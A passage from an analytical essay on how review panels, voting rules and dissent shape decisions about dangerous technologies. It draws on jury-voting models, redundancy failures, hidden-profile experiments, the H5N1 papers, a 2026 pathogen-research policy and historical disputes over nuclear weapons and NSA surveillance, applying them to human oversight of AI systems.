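The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has helped more often than it has harmed. The disagreement is sharpest over leaks. An entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives leaking information about weapons technologies as an example of the curse, yet a leak is sometimes the only way for outsiders to learn of an abuse. The model can't settle this, because it assumes that the people who hold back share the aims of the person who acts and have considered the question honestly. If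 an official exposes an unlawful programme, the silence of colleagues who run it is little evidence that exposure would be a mistake. The argument for conformity is much stronger when the act is building or releasing something that nobody can take back.

### When unanimity makes people hide what they know

Requiring unanimity would stop any official from acting alone, but it could also lead officials to discount their own doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed this problem in a model of jurors who want the right verdict and consider when their own vote matters. If conviction takes a unanimous vote, a juror's vote changes the result only when all the others vote to convict, and in that case the others have probably seen evidence of guilt. A juror with doubts may reasonably conclude that the others know better and vote to convict.

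The same reasoning applies when three reviewers must all approve a system. Suppose one of them finds a fault. That reviewer's objection changes the outcome only if the other two approve, and two honest approvals combined with one bad finding still favour "safe" by 9 to 7. If the system was as likely to be safe as not before the review, and rejecting a safe system is as bad as approving an unsafe one, this reviewer should approve.

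If every reviewer always reasoned this way, approvals would carry no information, so in the model's equilibrium each reviewer hides a bad finding only some of the time. With three reviewers, each hides a bad finding 6 per cent of the time, which raises the chance that all three approve an unsafe system from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent. With ten, each hides a bad finding 69 per cent of the time. Ten honest reviewers would all approve an unsafe system about six times in a million, but ten strategic reviewers do so 8 per cent of the time, twice as often as three strategic reviewers. The ten strategic reviewers also still reject 27 per cent of safe systems.

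The flaw depends on the stakes. If a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection, approval is justified only when the odds that the system is safe exceed 9 to 1. With three reviewers, two approvals and one bad finding put the odds at only 9 to 7, so the reviewer with the bad finding has no reason to hide it. With five, four approvals and one bad finding put the odds above 11 to 1, so that reviewer does have a reason. In this model, reviewers are tempted to hide bad findings only when the rule requires more approvals than the stakes justify.

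*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested this theory on volunteers in groups of three or six. Each volunteer got a private clue, and a "conviction" took either a majority or a unanimous vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which the theory does not predict. Unanimity therefore seems to protect against false approval better than Feddersen and Pesendorfer feared, though not as well as the simple multiplication suggests.

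Their basic model also leaves out discussion before the vote. Real reviewers can tell each other about bad test results instead of guessing what the others know. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought. An agency can avoid much of the problem by collecting each reviewer's findings in writing, separately from the vote. It would still have to deal with officials who hide a fault to protect their careers, which is probably the more common motive in government.

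### Why extra checkers may not help

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could reduce security, and described three ways this could happen.

Adding safeguards can reduce security in three ways. The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. For example, an extra guard may be a thief's accomplice who lets others past the rest. If one guard in a thousand would do this, a force of a hundred has a nearly 10 per cent chance of including at least one. The second is shirking, when each guard takes less care because others are also watching. The third is overcompensation, when managers feel safer and so take more risks.

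Each joint in Challenger's booster rockets had two O-rings. In its written recommendation to launch, Thiokol argued that if the first did not seal, the second would. The backup made a risky launch look acceptable, although the same cold could stiffen both rings.

Shirking has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of extra reviewers. If one careful reviewer passes 30 per cent of unsafe systems, three reviewers who relax because they have colleagues would each have to pass more than two thirds before the three together did worse. A shared fault does damage much sooner. A 5 per cent chance that something leads all three to approve an unsafe system raises the hierarchy's rate of false approval from 2.7 to 7.6 per cent. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simplified security force as guards were added, and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode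 error. The simulation tests whether the reasoning is consistent, but it does not show how real guards behave.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists have more experience than AI developers of asking a panel whether to release something dangerous. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin. The research was dual-use because its results could help health officials watch for a pandemic but could also help someone start one.

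The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the teams should publish. In December 2011 the board recommended that the papers appear without key details. It reversed itself at the end of March 2012, unanimously backing full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and voting 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

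NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the researchers had rewritten their papers after presenting more data at a World Health Organization meeting in February. The board had also seen unpublished evidence about how the virus was evolving in the wild, and was due to receive a classified security briefing. The majority now thought that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the data could improve surveillance of flu in birds and people, and that withholding them would damage international cooperation. There was no working system for sharing the withheld details only with people who needed them.

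The six dissenters drew the opposite conclusion from Fouchier's paper. They thought his modified viruses spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original strain, so the paper could help somebody misuse the work in the near future. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory and surveillance was too poor to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains.

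New information can explain why the board changed its mind but not why it split, because all 18 voting members had the same two papers. They disagreed partly about how dangerous Fouchier's viruses were and partly about how soon any benefit would arrive. The vote was enough to support publication under a simple-majority or two-thirds rule, but a three-quarters rule would have blocked it. Both papers came out later in 2012. Nobody has publicly linked them to an attack, but this is weak evidence that the majority was right, because the dissenters feared an event that was unlikely in any given decade.

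The board could only advise. Its recommendations went to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the health secretary, according to NSABB (2012), and the secretary accepted them in April. The vote also came very late, when the viruses already existed. The board said officials should deal with such risks early in the research rather than when a paper is ready for publication.

### The rules on risky pathogen research in 2026

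The day before the board announced its votes, the government issued a policy requiring agencies to routinely review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported. According to Reason (2025), the government paused funding for some experiments in 2014, let them resume under a 2017 framework if a health department panel reviewed the riskiest, and issued a further policy in 2024. Critics complained throughout that the most dangerous work was getting through. In May 2025, President Trump issued an order that suspended this research and called for new rules.

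The U.S. Government issued those rules on 20 July 2026 in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Work that might have such an outcome can still get federal funding, but only after a single independent body for the whole government has reviewed it to make sure it does not fall under the ban.

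The policy uses both of Sah and Stiglitz's structures. The scientist in charge must say in writing whether a project is risky, the research institution must certify that answer, and the funding agency must check it. Any of them can flag the project for closer review, so a risky proposal avoids that review only if all of them miss the risk. A flagged project must then get through an institutional panel of at least five experts, followed by the independent body and then the agency. This combination is sensible because a needless review does much less harm than a dangerous experiment.

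The policy's independent body makes a recommendation, however, and the funding agency makes the decision, so the body may not have a veto. The agencies that want to fund research also set the body up, although its members must have no conflicts of interest. The body writes its own procedures, so the policy does not specify how many members must agree. A single body for the whole government should make decisions more consistent, but if its members all overlook the same problem, there is no second body to catch it.

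The penalties may matter as much as the structure. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be shut out of life sciences grants for up to five years. Nobody faces a comparable penalty for stopping a harmless experiment. Suppose this makes each of the three reviewers in the earlier example more cautious, so that they approve safe projects 70 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 10 per cent. A chain of three would approve one unsafe project in a thousand but block about two thirds of the safe ones.

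The American Society for Microbiology said that the US policy on gain-of-function research defines several kinds of research broadly, and that shutting them down would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse people about what the government will fund. Vague definitions are a particular problem when many reviewers must approve a project, because each has to guess what the definitions mean and any one of those guesses can stop the work.

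The new system's independent body was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance by mid-November. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all the research it had flagged on hold until its own requirements were ready.

Purely computational research falls outside the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Otherwise, a team may use federal money to design a new form of a pathogen with AI, but the policy applies as soon as the team proposes to make it. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both AI and biology.

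An agency writing similar rules for AI could fairly easily copy the division between flagging and approving, but the exception for urgent work would be harder to transfer. After consulting the White House, the head of a department can ask the independent body to finish within 30 days instead of 90 if the research responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. This exception should cover a small share of biology projects. But officials could claim that almost any military AI programme is critical to national security, so the fast review would soon become the ordinary one.

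## Does dissent improve group decisions in experiments?

Officials usually talk before they decide, and one of them may know something the others don't. Voting rules don't account for this because they treat each reviewer's judgement as fixed. Since the 1980s psychologists have tested whether disagreement helps groups find facts that would change members' minds. In the laboratory it often does, especially if one of the dissenters is right. In surveys of working teams, however, teams that argue more tend to perform no better, or slightly worse.

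### Hidden profiles

Suppose three officials review an AI system with four strengths and six faults. All three know about the strengths, but each knows about a different two of the faults. Each counts four points in favour and two against, so all three approve, although together they know of more faults than strengths. This can happen without pressure or dishonesty. Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a problem whose best answer appears only when people combine facts they hold separately.

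In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. When every member had read all the points, 83 per cent of groups chose A. In the remaining groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and 18 per cent of groups chose A. Members of these groups could have assembled the full list by talking, although they rarely chose A, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ.

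Stasser and Titus argued that people mostly bring up facts that support the view they already hold, and that groups mostly discuss facts that everyone already knows. The second tendency arises partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each of four people has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one.

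Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis pooled 65 hidden-profile studies, in which group members hold different facts. These groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two more results from the meta-analysis. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56, a large effect, with the extent to which groups pooled the facts that only one member knew, but only 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on those facts. Getting a fact mentioned at all seems to matter more than how much of the discussion it takes up.

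A group may choose wrongly even if its members share every fact, because people judge new facts by the opinion they already have. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly in that case.

### Disagreement before the discussion

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups choose the best candidate, A. In some groups, they gave two members facts that favoured candidate B and the other two members facts that favoured candidate C. Of these groups, 12 per cent chose A, compared with 24 per cent of groups in which every member's facts favoured B, a difference that could easily be chance. But the experiment was a poor test of dissent, because all but six of its 56 groups started out with some disagreement.

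Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, designed a better experiment, in which they asked students to choose one of four pilots for an airline. Each student studied part of the information and privately named a favourite. The researchers used these answers to form 135 groups of three. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, but the information they were given led most students to prefer another pilot.

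| Opinions before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong pilot | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

The surprising result is in the second row, where the groups did better even though every member started out wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. Members of one unanimous group named their favourite and finished without mentioning any facts. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making people discuss the best pilot more, and one dissenter was as useful as a three-way split.

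There is fairly secure evidence that groups benefit from a dissenter who is right, but less secure evidence that they benefit from disagreement alone. If one fewer of those 46 groups had found the answer, the difference from the unanimous groups would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random, because they needed particular combinations of opinions. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001), students chose a professor from three candidates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report that none of the unanimous groups found the best candidate, and 5 per cent of groups with a lone dissenter did. The rate was 50 per cent when all three members disagreed, but in those groups one member always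 favoured the best candidate.

A bigger difficulty in applying these results to safety reviews is that a hidden profile is built so that most people start out wrong. The experiments therefore measure how often dissent corrects a wrong decision, but not how often it overturns a right one. Suppose a panel starts out favouring approval in every review, and one system in ten is unsafe. If dissent raised the rate of correction from 7 to 26 per cent, it would prevent about two false approvals in every hundred reviews. But if it also made the panel reject more than about 2 per cent of the safe systems, it would increase the total number of mistakes. If a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection, however, dissent would be worth having as long as the panel rejected fewer than about 19 per cent of the safe systems.

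A panel may be able to get some of the same benefit without waiting for someone to disagree, by exchanging facts before anyone states a preference. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups that exchanged facts first found the best answer 40 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for groups that began by stating their preferences. A chair who opens by asking each office for its position probably makes the panel less likely to find the best answer, which is another reason to collect reviewers' findings separately from their votes.

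### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

If everyone on a panel agrees, its chair can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan. Charles Schwenk reviewed research on this technique in 1990. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the technique also gives the discussion more structure, so the improvement may not come from the dissent.

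Later results are mixed. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. They warned that the benefit might shrink when the best answer was harder to find. Nicholson and colleagues describe another experiment in which each group member had to argue for a different candidate. These groups brought out more of the facts that only one person knew, but their decisions were no better.

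The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation somebody should receive. Each read arguments that the researchers had prepared but presented as coming from other participants. Two of these supposed participants wanted a low award, as the real one did, and in some versions a third argued for a high award. Some people learned that this dissenter was sincere, while others read the same arguments but learned that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

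The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the opinion they already held. In 2001, Nemeth's team published a follow-up that measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. A sincere dissenter did better on these measures than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to believe the assigned position. Assigning the role therefore seems to weaken the effect, perhaps because listeners treat the argument as part of a procedure. Nemeth said in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, and that you can't argue with somebody who is pretending.

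These experiments counted thoughts and ideas rather than correct decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also caution that reading a dissenting opinion by oneself may be quite different from arguing about it in a group. Still, an agency that wants criticism of an AI system would probably do better to ask somebody who already has doubts than to assign a supporter to argue against it. If nobody admits to doubts, a devil's advocate is a reasonable second choice, and the assignment may give a nervous official some protection when raising a real doubt.

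Nicholson and colleagues tried a technique that doesn't need a dissenter. They asked groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and to explain why. The groups exchanged information better and made better choices in a hiring task. The technique resembles the "premortem" that some organisations use on their plans, and a review panel could easily try it.

### Conflict in working teams

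Researchers who study workplaces distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal. De Dreu and Weingart reviewed 30 studies and found that teams with more task conflict performed worse, although by about 2000 management textbooks taught that it was largely useful. The average correlation with performance was −0.20 for task conflict, which therefore accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences in performance, and −0.25 for relationship conflict. Conflict was also more harmful in complex work, such as making decisions, than in routine production, contrary to what many researchers had expected.

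De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, repeated the analysis with 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. This time the average correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.01, or practically zero. The correlation was more favourable among top management teams, in studies that measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance, and where task conflict was less closely associated with personal conflict.

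Yuan, Yin and Sun later added newer studies in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* and found that task conflict goes with worse performance on average, which supports the earlier, pessimistic view. They found the same for relationship conflict, disputes about how to organise the work and struggles over status. However, the link between task conflict and performance varied a great deal between settings, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

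The experiments and these surveys can both be right, because they measure different things. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues compared groups by what their members thought before they met. The studies in De Dreu and Weingart's analysis mostly used employees' reports of how often their team disagreed. A failing team will probably argue more, so some of the correlation may exist because bad performance causes conflict. A team that settles a disagreement in ten minutes may also report little conflict, even though the disagreement helped it.

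The two kinds of research also define success differently. In the pilot experiment, only the right answer counted. Measures of a team's overall performance can include how much it produced, so a week-long argument could count against the team even if it prevented a serious mistake. For a high-risk AI system, the laboratory measure is more relevant, although delay also has drawbacks.

Still, the surveys point to a danger that may not appear in a single short experiment. In De Dreu and Weingart's data, task conflict and relationship conflict had a correlation of 0.54, so teams that disagreed about the work often had personal disputes as well. De Dreu and Weingart suggest that a little disagreement makes people think harder, while intense conflict overloads them. They cite an experiment in which people who expected a hostile negotiation became less flexible and less creative, while those who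 expected a cooperative one did not. The best explanation for the mixed evidence is probably that disagreement helps until people are mainly trying to beat each other rather than learn from it.

### Students and officials

Most of the hidden-profile experiments described here used students, who had little reason to hide anything. In the pilot experiment, each student received nine euros, and the members of a group that chose correctly entered a draw for music vouchers. No one could lose a promotion by objecting. The students also knew that a correct answer existed and that each of them had some unique information, which officials reviewing a new AI system often won't know.

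Experienced people can fail in the same way. Clinical teams were significantly more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis when their members held different facts about the patient, according to *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article about group decisions in children's heart medicine. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied devil's advocacy with fast-advancing middle managers rather than students.

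In one respect the experiments may make groups look worse than they are. Stasser and Titus took away the information sheets before the discussion, as did Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, so people had to argue from memory. Officials can bring documents and ask for another meeting. They also often know who the experts are, and Nicholson and colleagues list making clear who knows what among the methods that have improved decisions. They list making a group answerable to an outside audience among the methods that have not, which is a small reason not to expect outside scrutiny alone to make officials share what they know.

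Toma and Butera, in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, point out that group members often have reasons to compete. An official whose office wants to run an AI programme may keep quiet about a fault that would get the programme cancelled, or may mention faults only in a rival's programme. In a classic hidden-profile experiment, people leave out facts because they forget them or don't see why they matter. Better procedures can help with that, but they are much less likely to work on someone who withholds a fact on purpose.

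Students in these experiments could tell their group everything they knew, but secrecy can stop even honest officials from doing the same. If a tester's results are classified and a lawyer on the panel lacks the clearance to see them, the panel can't combine those results with what the lawyer knows, however freely its members disagree. Someone with access to both would have to combine them.

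## What did disagreement change in earlier secret weapons and surveillance programmes?

In three American disputes, people inside a secret programme objected to it or to how it would be used. In 1945, scientists who had helped to build the atomic bomb asked the government not to drop it on Japan without warning. In 1949, government advisers opposed building the hydrogen bomb, and in 2004, Justice Department lawyers refused to certify a surveillance programme. The scientists and the advisers failed. The lawyers partly succeeded, though they won less than popular accounts suggest.

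### The atomic bomb, 1945

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945. A month later, in *The Franck Report*, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They expected secrecy to protect the United States for only a few years, and thought a surprise attack would lose the country the trust it needed to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. Instead, they proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If a ban was hopeless and an arms race was coming anyway, they argued, the United States should put off revealing that the bomb worked and use the time to extend its lead.

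Franck's group finished its report on 11 June. The Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, told the committee that their colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb, but that they themselves could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", according to Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*.

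The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American project in 1939, tried to reach President Truman directly. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. He and 69 others in Chicago signed it. Another 67 scientists, including Gest, signed a version at the project's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee that asked for a demonstration before the bomb was used.

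Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and on 19 July he gave the petition to Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it on 25 July to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves's office delivered it to War Secretary Henry Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant put it in the secret file. The reasons, according to a 1946 War Department memo, were that the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had expressed their views through Oppenheimer's panel, and Truman was abroad.

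Nichols did recommend sending the papers to the president, but "with the proper comments". He told Groves that on the whole they supported the existing plans, and cited a poll of the Chicago scientists. In that poll, 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan and a new chance to surrender before full use. Nichols later added these together and wrote that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. But another 26 per cent had wanted a demonstration in the United States, and adding them to the same 46 per cent gives 72 per cent who wanted a demonstration before full use. A one-line summary for Truman could have reported either total, depending on who wrote it.

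The petition would probably have failed even if Truman had read it. Ralph Bard, the navy's undersecretary and a member of the Interim Committee, also objected to an attack without warning. He resigned, got a meeting with Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion of Japan unnecessary, with no visible effect. Truman later told an aide that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Even Gest, who had every reason to think the petition mattered, believes the project had too much momentum by then to stop. Still, the officials who held the petition back kept Truman from judging it himself.

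After the bombings, Szilard tried to make the petition public. An army officer told him to keep it secret, and guessed that Groves was worried readers would conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958. Gene Dannen, a researcher who identified the signers, found two lists in the same file that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates they left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but unproven.

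### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, about as soon as Franck's group had forecast. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which was expected to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the Super. Oppenheimer chaired the nine-member committee, which could only give advice.

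Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met at the end of October 1949, and none endorsed the plan to develop the hydrogen bomb. They objected to a weapon with no upper limit on its power, which they thought nobody could use without killing vast numbers of civilians. They still thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They also supported other work on nuclear weapons, and recommended making atomic bombs available for battlefield use and studying how to produce more bomb material.

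The eight members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never build it, whatever the Soviet Union did, because a large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used harsher language, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted a less absolute commitment. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought that existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

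The five commissioners also split. Lilienthal told Truman in a memorandum (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*) that he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the bomb "at this time". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to develop the bomb with the Defense Department's agreement. Dean feared that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Smyth replied in effect that a refusal was easier to reverse than a full-speed programme. Their dispute was not mainly about technical facts, because all five accepted a list of them, including that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb in about the same time as the United States.

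Normally the commission consulted the Defense Department and then decided for itself whether to develop a new type of weapon. This time it left the decision to Truman because the stakes were so high, so the three commissioners who opposed the bomb could only advise him, even though they were a majority. They might not have held out for long anyway, since a congressional committee was preparing to press for the bomb.

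Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). His letter to Lilienthal the same day was narrower, directing the commission to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, at a pace it would set with the Defense Department (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 2023).

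Truman's order to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible was in practice an order to build one and explode it, because the advisers had explained that only a full test could show whether a design worked. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes the paper behind the order, in which officials asked whether a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. AI developers face a similar problem when the only reliable way to learn what a large model can do is to train it.

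The objectors got three months of debate at the highest level and a public announcement, which the commissioners had wanted. Truman also ordered a review of American strategy, but work on the bomb continued.

### The Oppenheimer hearing, 1954

In December 1953 the commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its general manager, Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, but Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb and of discouraging other scientists from working on it.

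At the hearing the following spring, the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer about the advice he had given in 1949. Oppenheimer had suggested that the committee's opposition was neither unqualified nor permanent. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Robb reminded him that he had signed a statement saying nobody should ever produce the bomb, and asked whether it opposed only a crash programme. "No. It opposed the program," Oppenheimer answered. Robb also challenged him for describing the committee as surprisingly unanimous. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, had been in Europe during the meeting and had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

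A three-man board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the Atomic Energy Commission confirmed the decision by four votes to one. Smyth dissented. The board's majority considered Oppenheimer loyal but found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission's majority based its decision on his character and associations instead. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

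Many scientists took the case as a warning. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, told the board that people could read the charges as putting a man on trial for his opinions. It is hard to measure how much advice the government lost, because people who decide to keep quiet leave no record of it. Scientists still had some official influence. Rabi, who had called the bomb evil, was chairing the General Advisory Committee at the time of the hearing, and scientists gained their own committee in the White House in 1957. The hearing probably frightened mainly people who, like Oppenheimer, had something in their past that an opponent could use.

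### Warrantless surveillance, 2004

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications in the United States without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally required. He renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified it "as to form and legality". The law did not require this signature, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009). But the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, thought it was important for reassuring the NSA and cooperating private companies. He also thought it would help politically if Congress or an inspector general investigated later.

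For two years the signature was easy to get. John Yoo was the only lawyer with access to the programme in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Even his boss didn't know about it. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. The CIA supplied a memo on the terrorist threat for each renewal, and if the memo did not make a compelling case, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more threat information or for revisions. No CIA director ever declined to sign a memo, and all these signatures made the programme look better checked than it was.

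The disagreement began after Yoo left in 2003. His successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, found that he had ignored an inconvenient part of the surveillance law in his opinions and misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing. Their main concern was the bulk collection of internet metadata, such as records of who had emailed whom. According to the Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet 'metadata' logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft*, the legal theory behind the collection was that the NSA did not "acquire" the data until an analyst selected some to look at. Philbin and Goldsmith took their concerns to the White House in December 2003, but advised Ashcroft to keep signing in the meantime.

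On 4 March 2004 Ashcroft agreed that the programme had serious legal problems, and later that day he fell badly ill. His deputy, James Comey, took over and refused to certify the next renewal unless the White House changed the programme. Vice President Dick Cheney told him that he was risking thousands of lives. On the evening of 10 March Gonzales and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature instead. By Comey's account, Ashcroft repeated the legal objections from his bed and said that Comey was now the attorney general. Bush renewed the programme the next morning anyway, with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's, so the refusal to sign did not by itself interrupt the programme.

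Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, drafted letters of resignation. Mueller wrote at about 1.30 a.m. on 12 March that he was withdrawing the bureau from the programme and would resign if Bush ordered it to continue. Later that morning Bush spoke to Comey and Mueller separately. Comey came away thinking that nobody had fully explained the objections to the president. Bush wrote in his memoir that he had not known of Ashcroft's conclusions, and Washingtonian's *Blissful Ignorance* (2010) found his ignorance extraordinary. According to Gonzales, though, Bush knew by 10 March that the two sides were deadlocked.

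History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. 'Fix' After Hospital Room Showdown* reports that Bush at first tried to save the programme unchanged by authorising the disputed collection retroactively, but this did not satisfy the lawyers. On 16 March Gonzales was still telling Comey that the president had settled the legal question. The next day Bush agreed to stop the activities that the Justice Department could not support.

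The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk on 26 March. But officials immediately began looking for another legal basis for it, according to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013). On 14 July, 110 days after collection stopped, the secret surveillance court signed an order that let it resume, according to a timeline by EFF, a digital-rights group.

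The NSA also went on intercepting international calls and emails that it linked to al-Qaeda. It brought these interceptions under court orders by early 2007, and a 2008 law allowed it to intercept international communications even more widely than Bush had. Salon's *George W. Bush's false heroes* (2014) harshly criticises the "heroic tale" of the hospital visit for reasons like these. Its criticism of the legend seems fair, but it seems hard on the lawyers, who had objected to surveillance without a legal basis rather than to surveillance as such. Their objections reduced data collection for 110 days and led to a judge, rather than the White House, setting limits on it. The NSA then had court orders it could violate, and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes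 violations of them.

### Advice, signatures and resignations

| Dispute | Who objected | Route | What they could block | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
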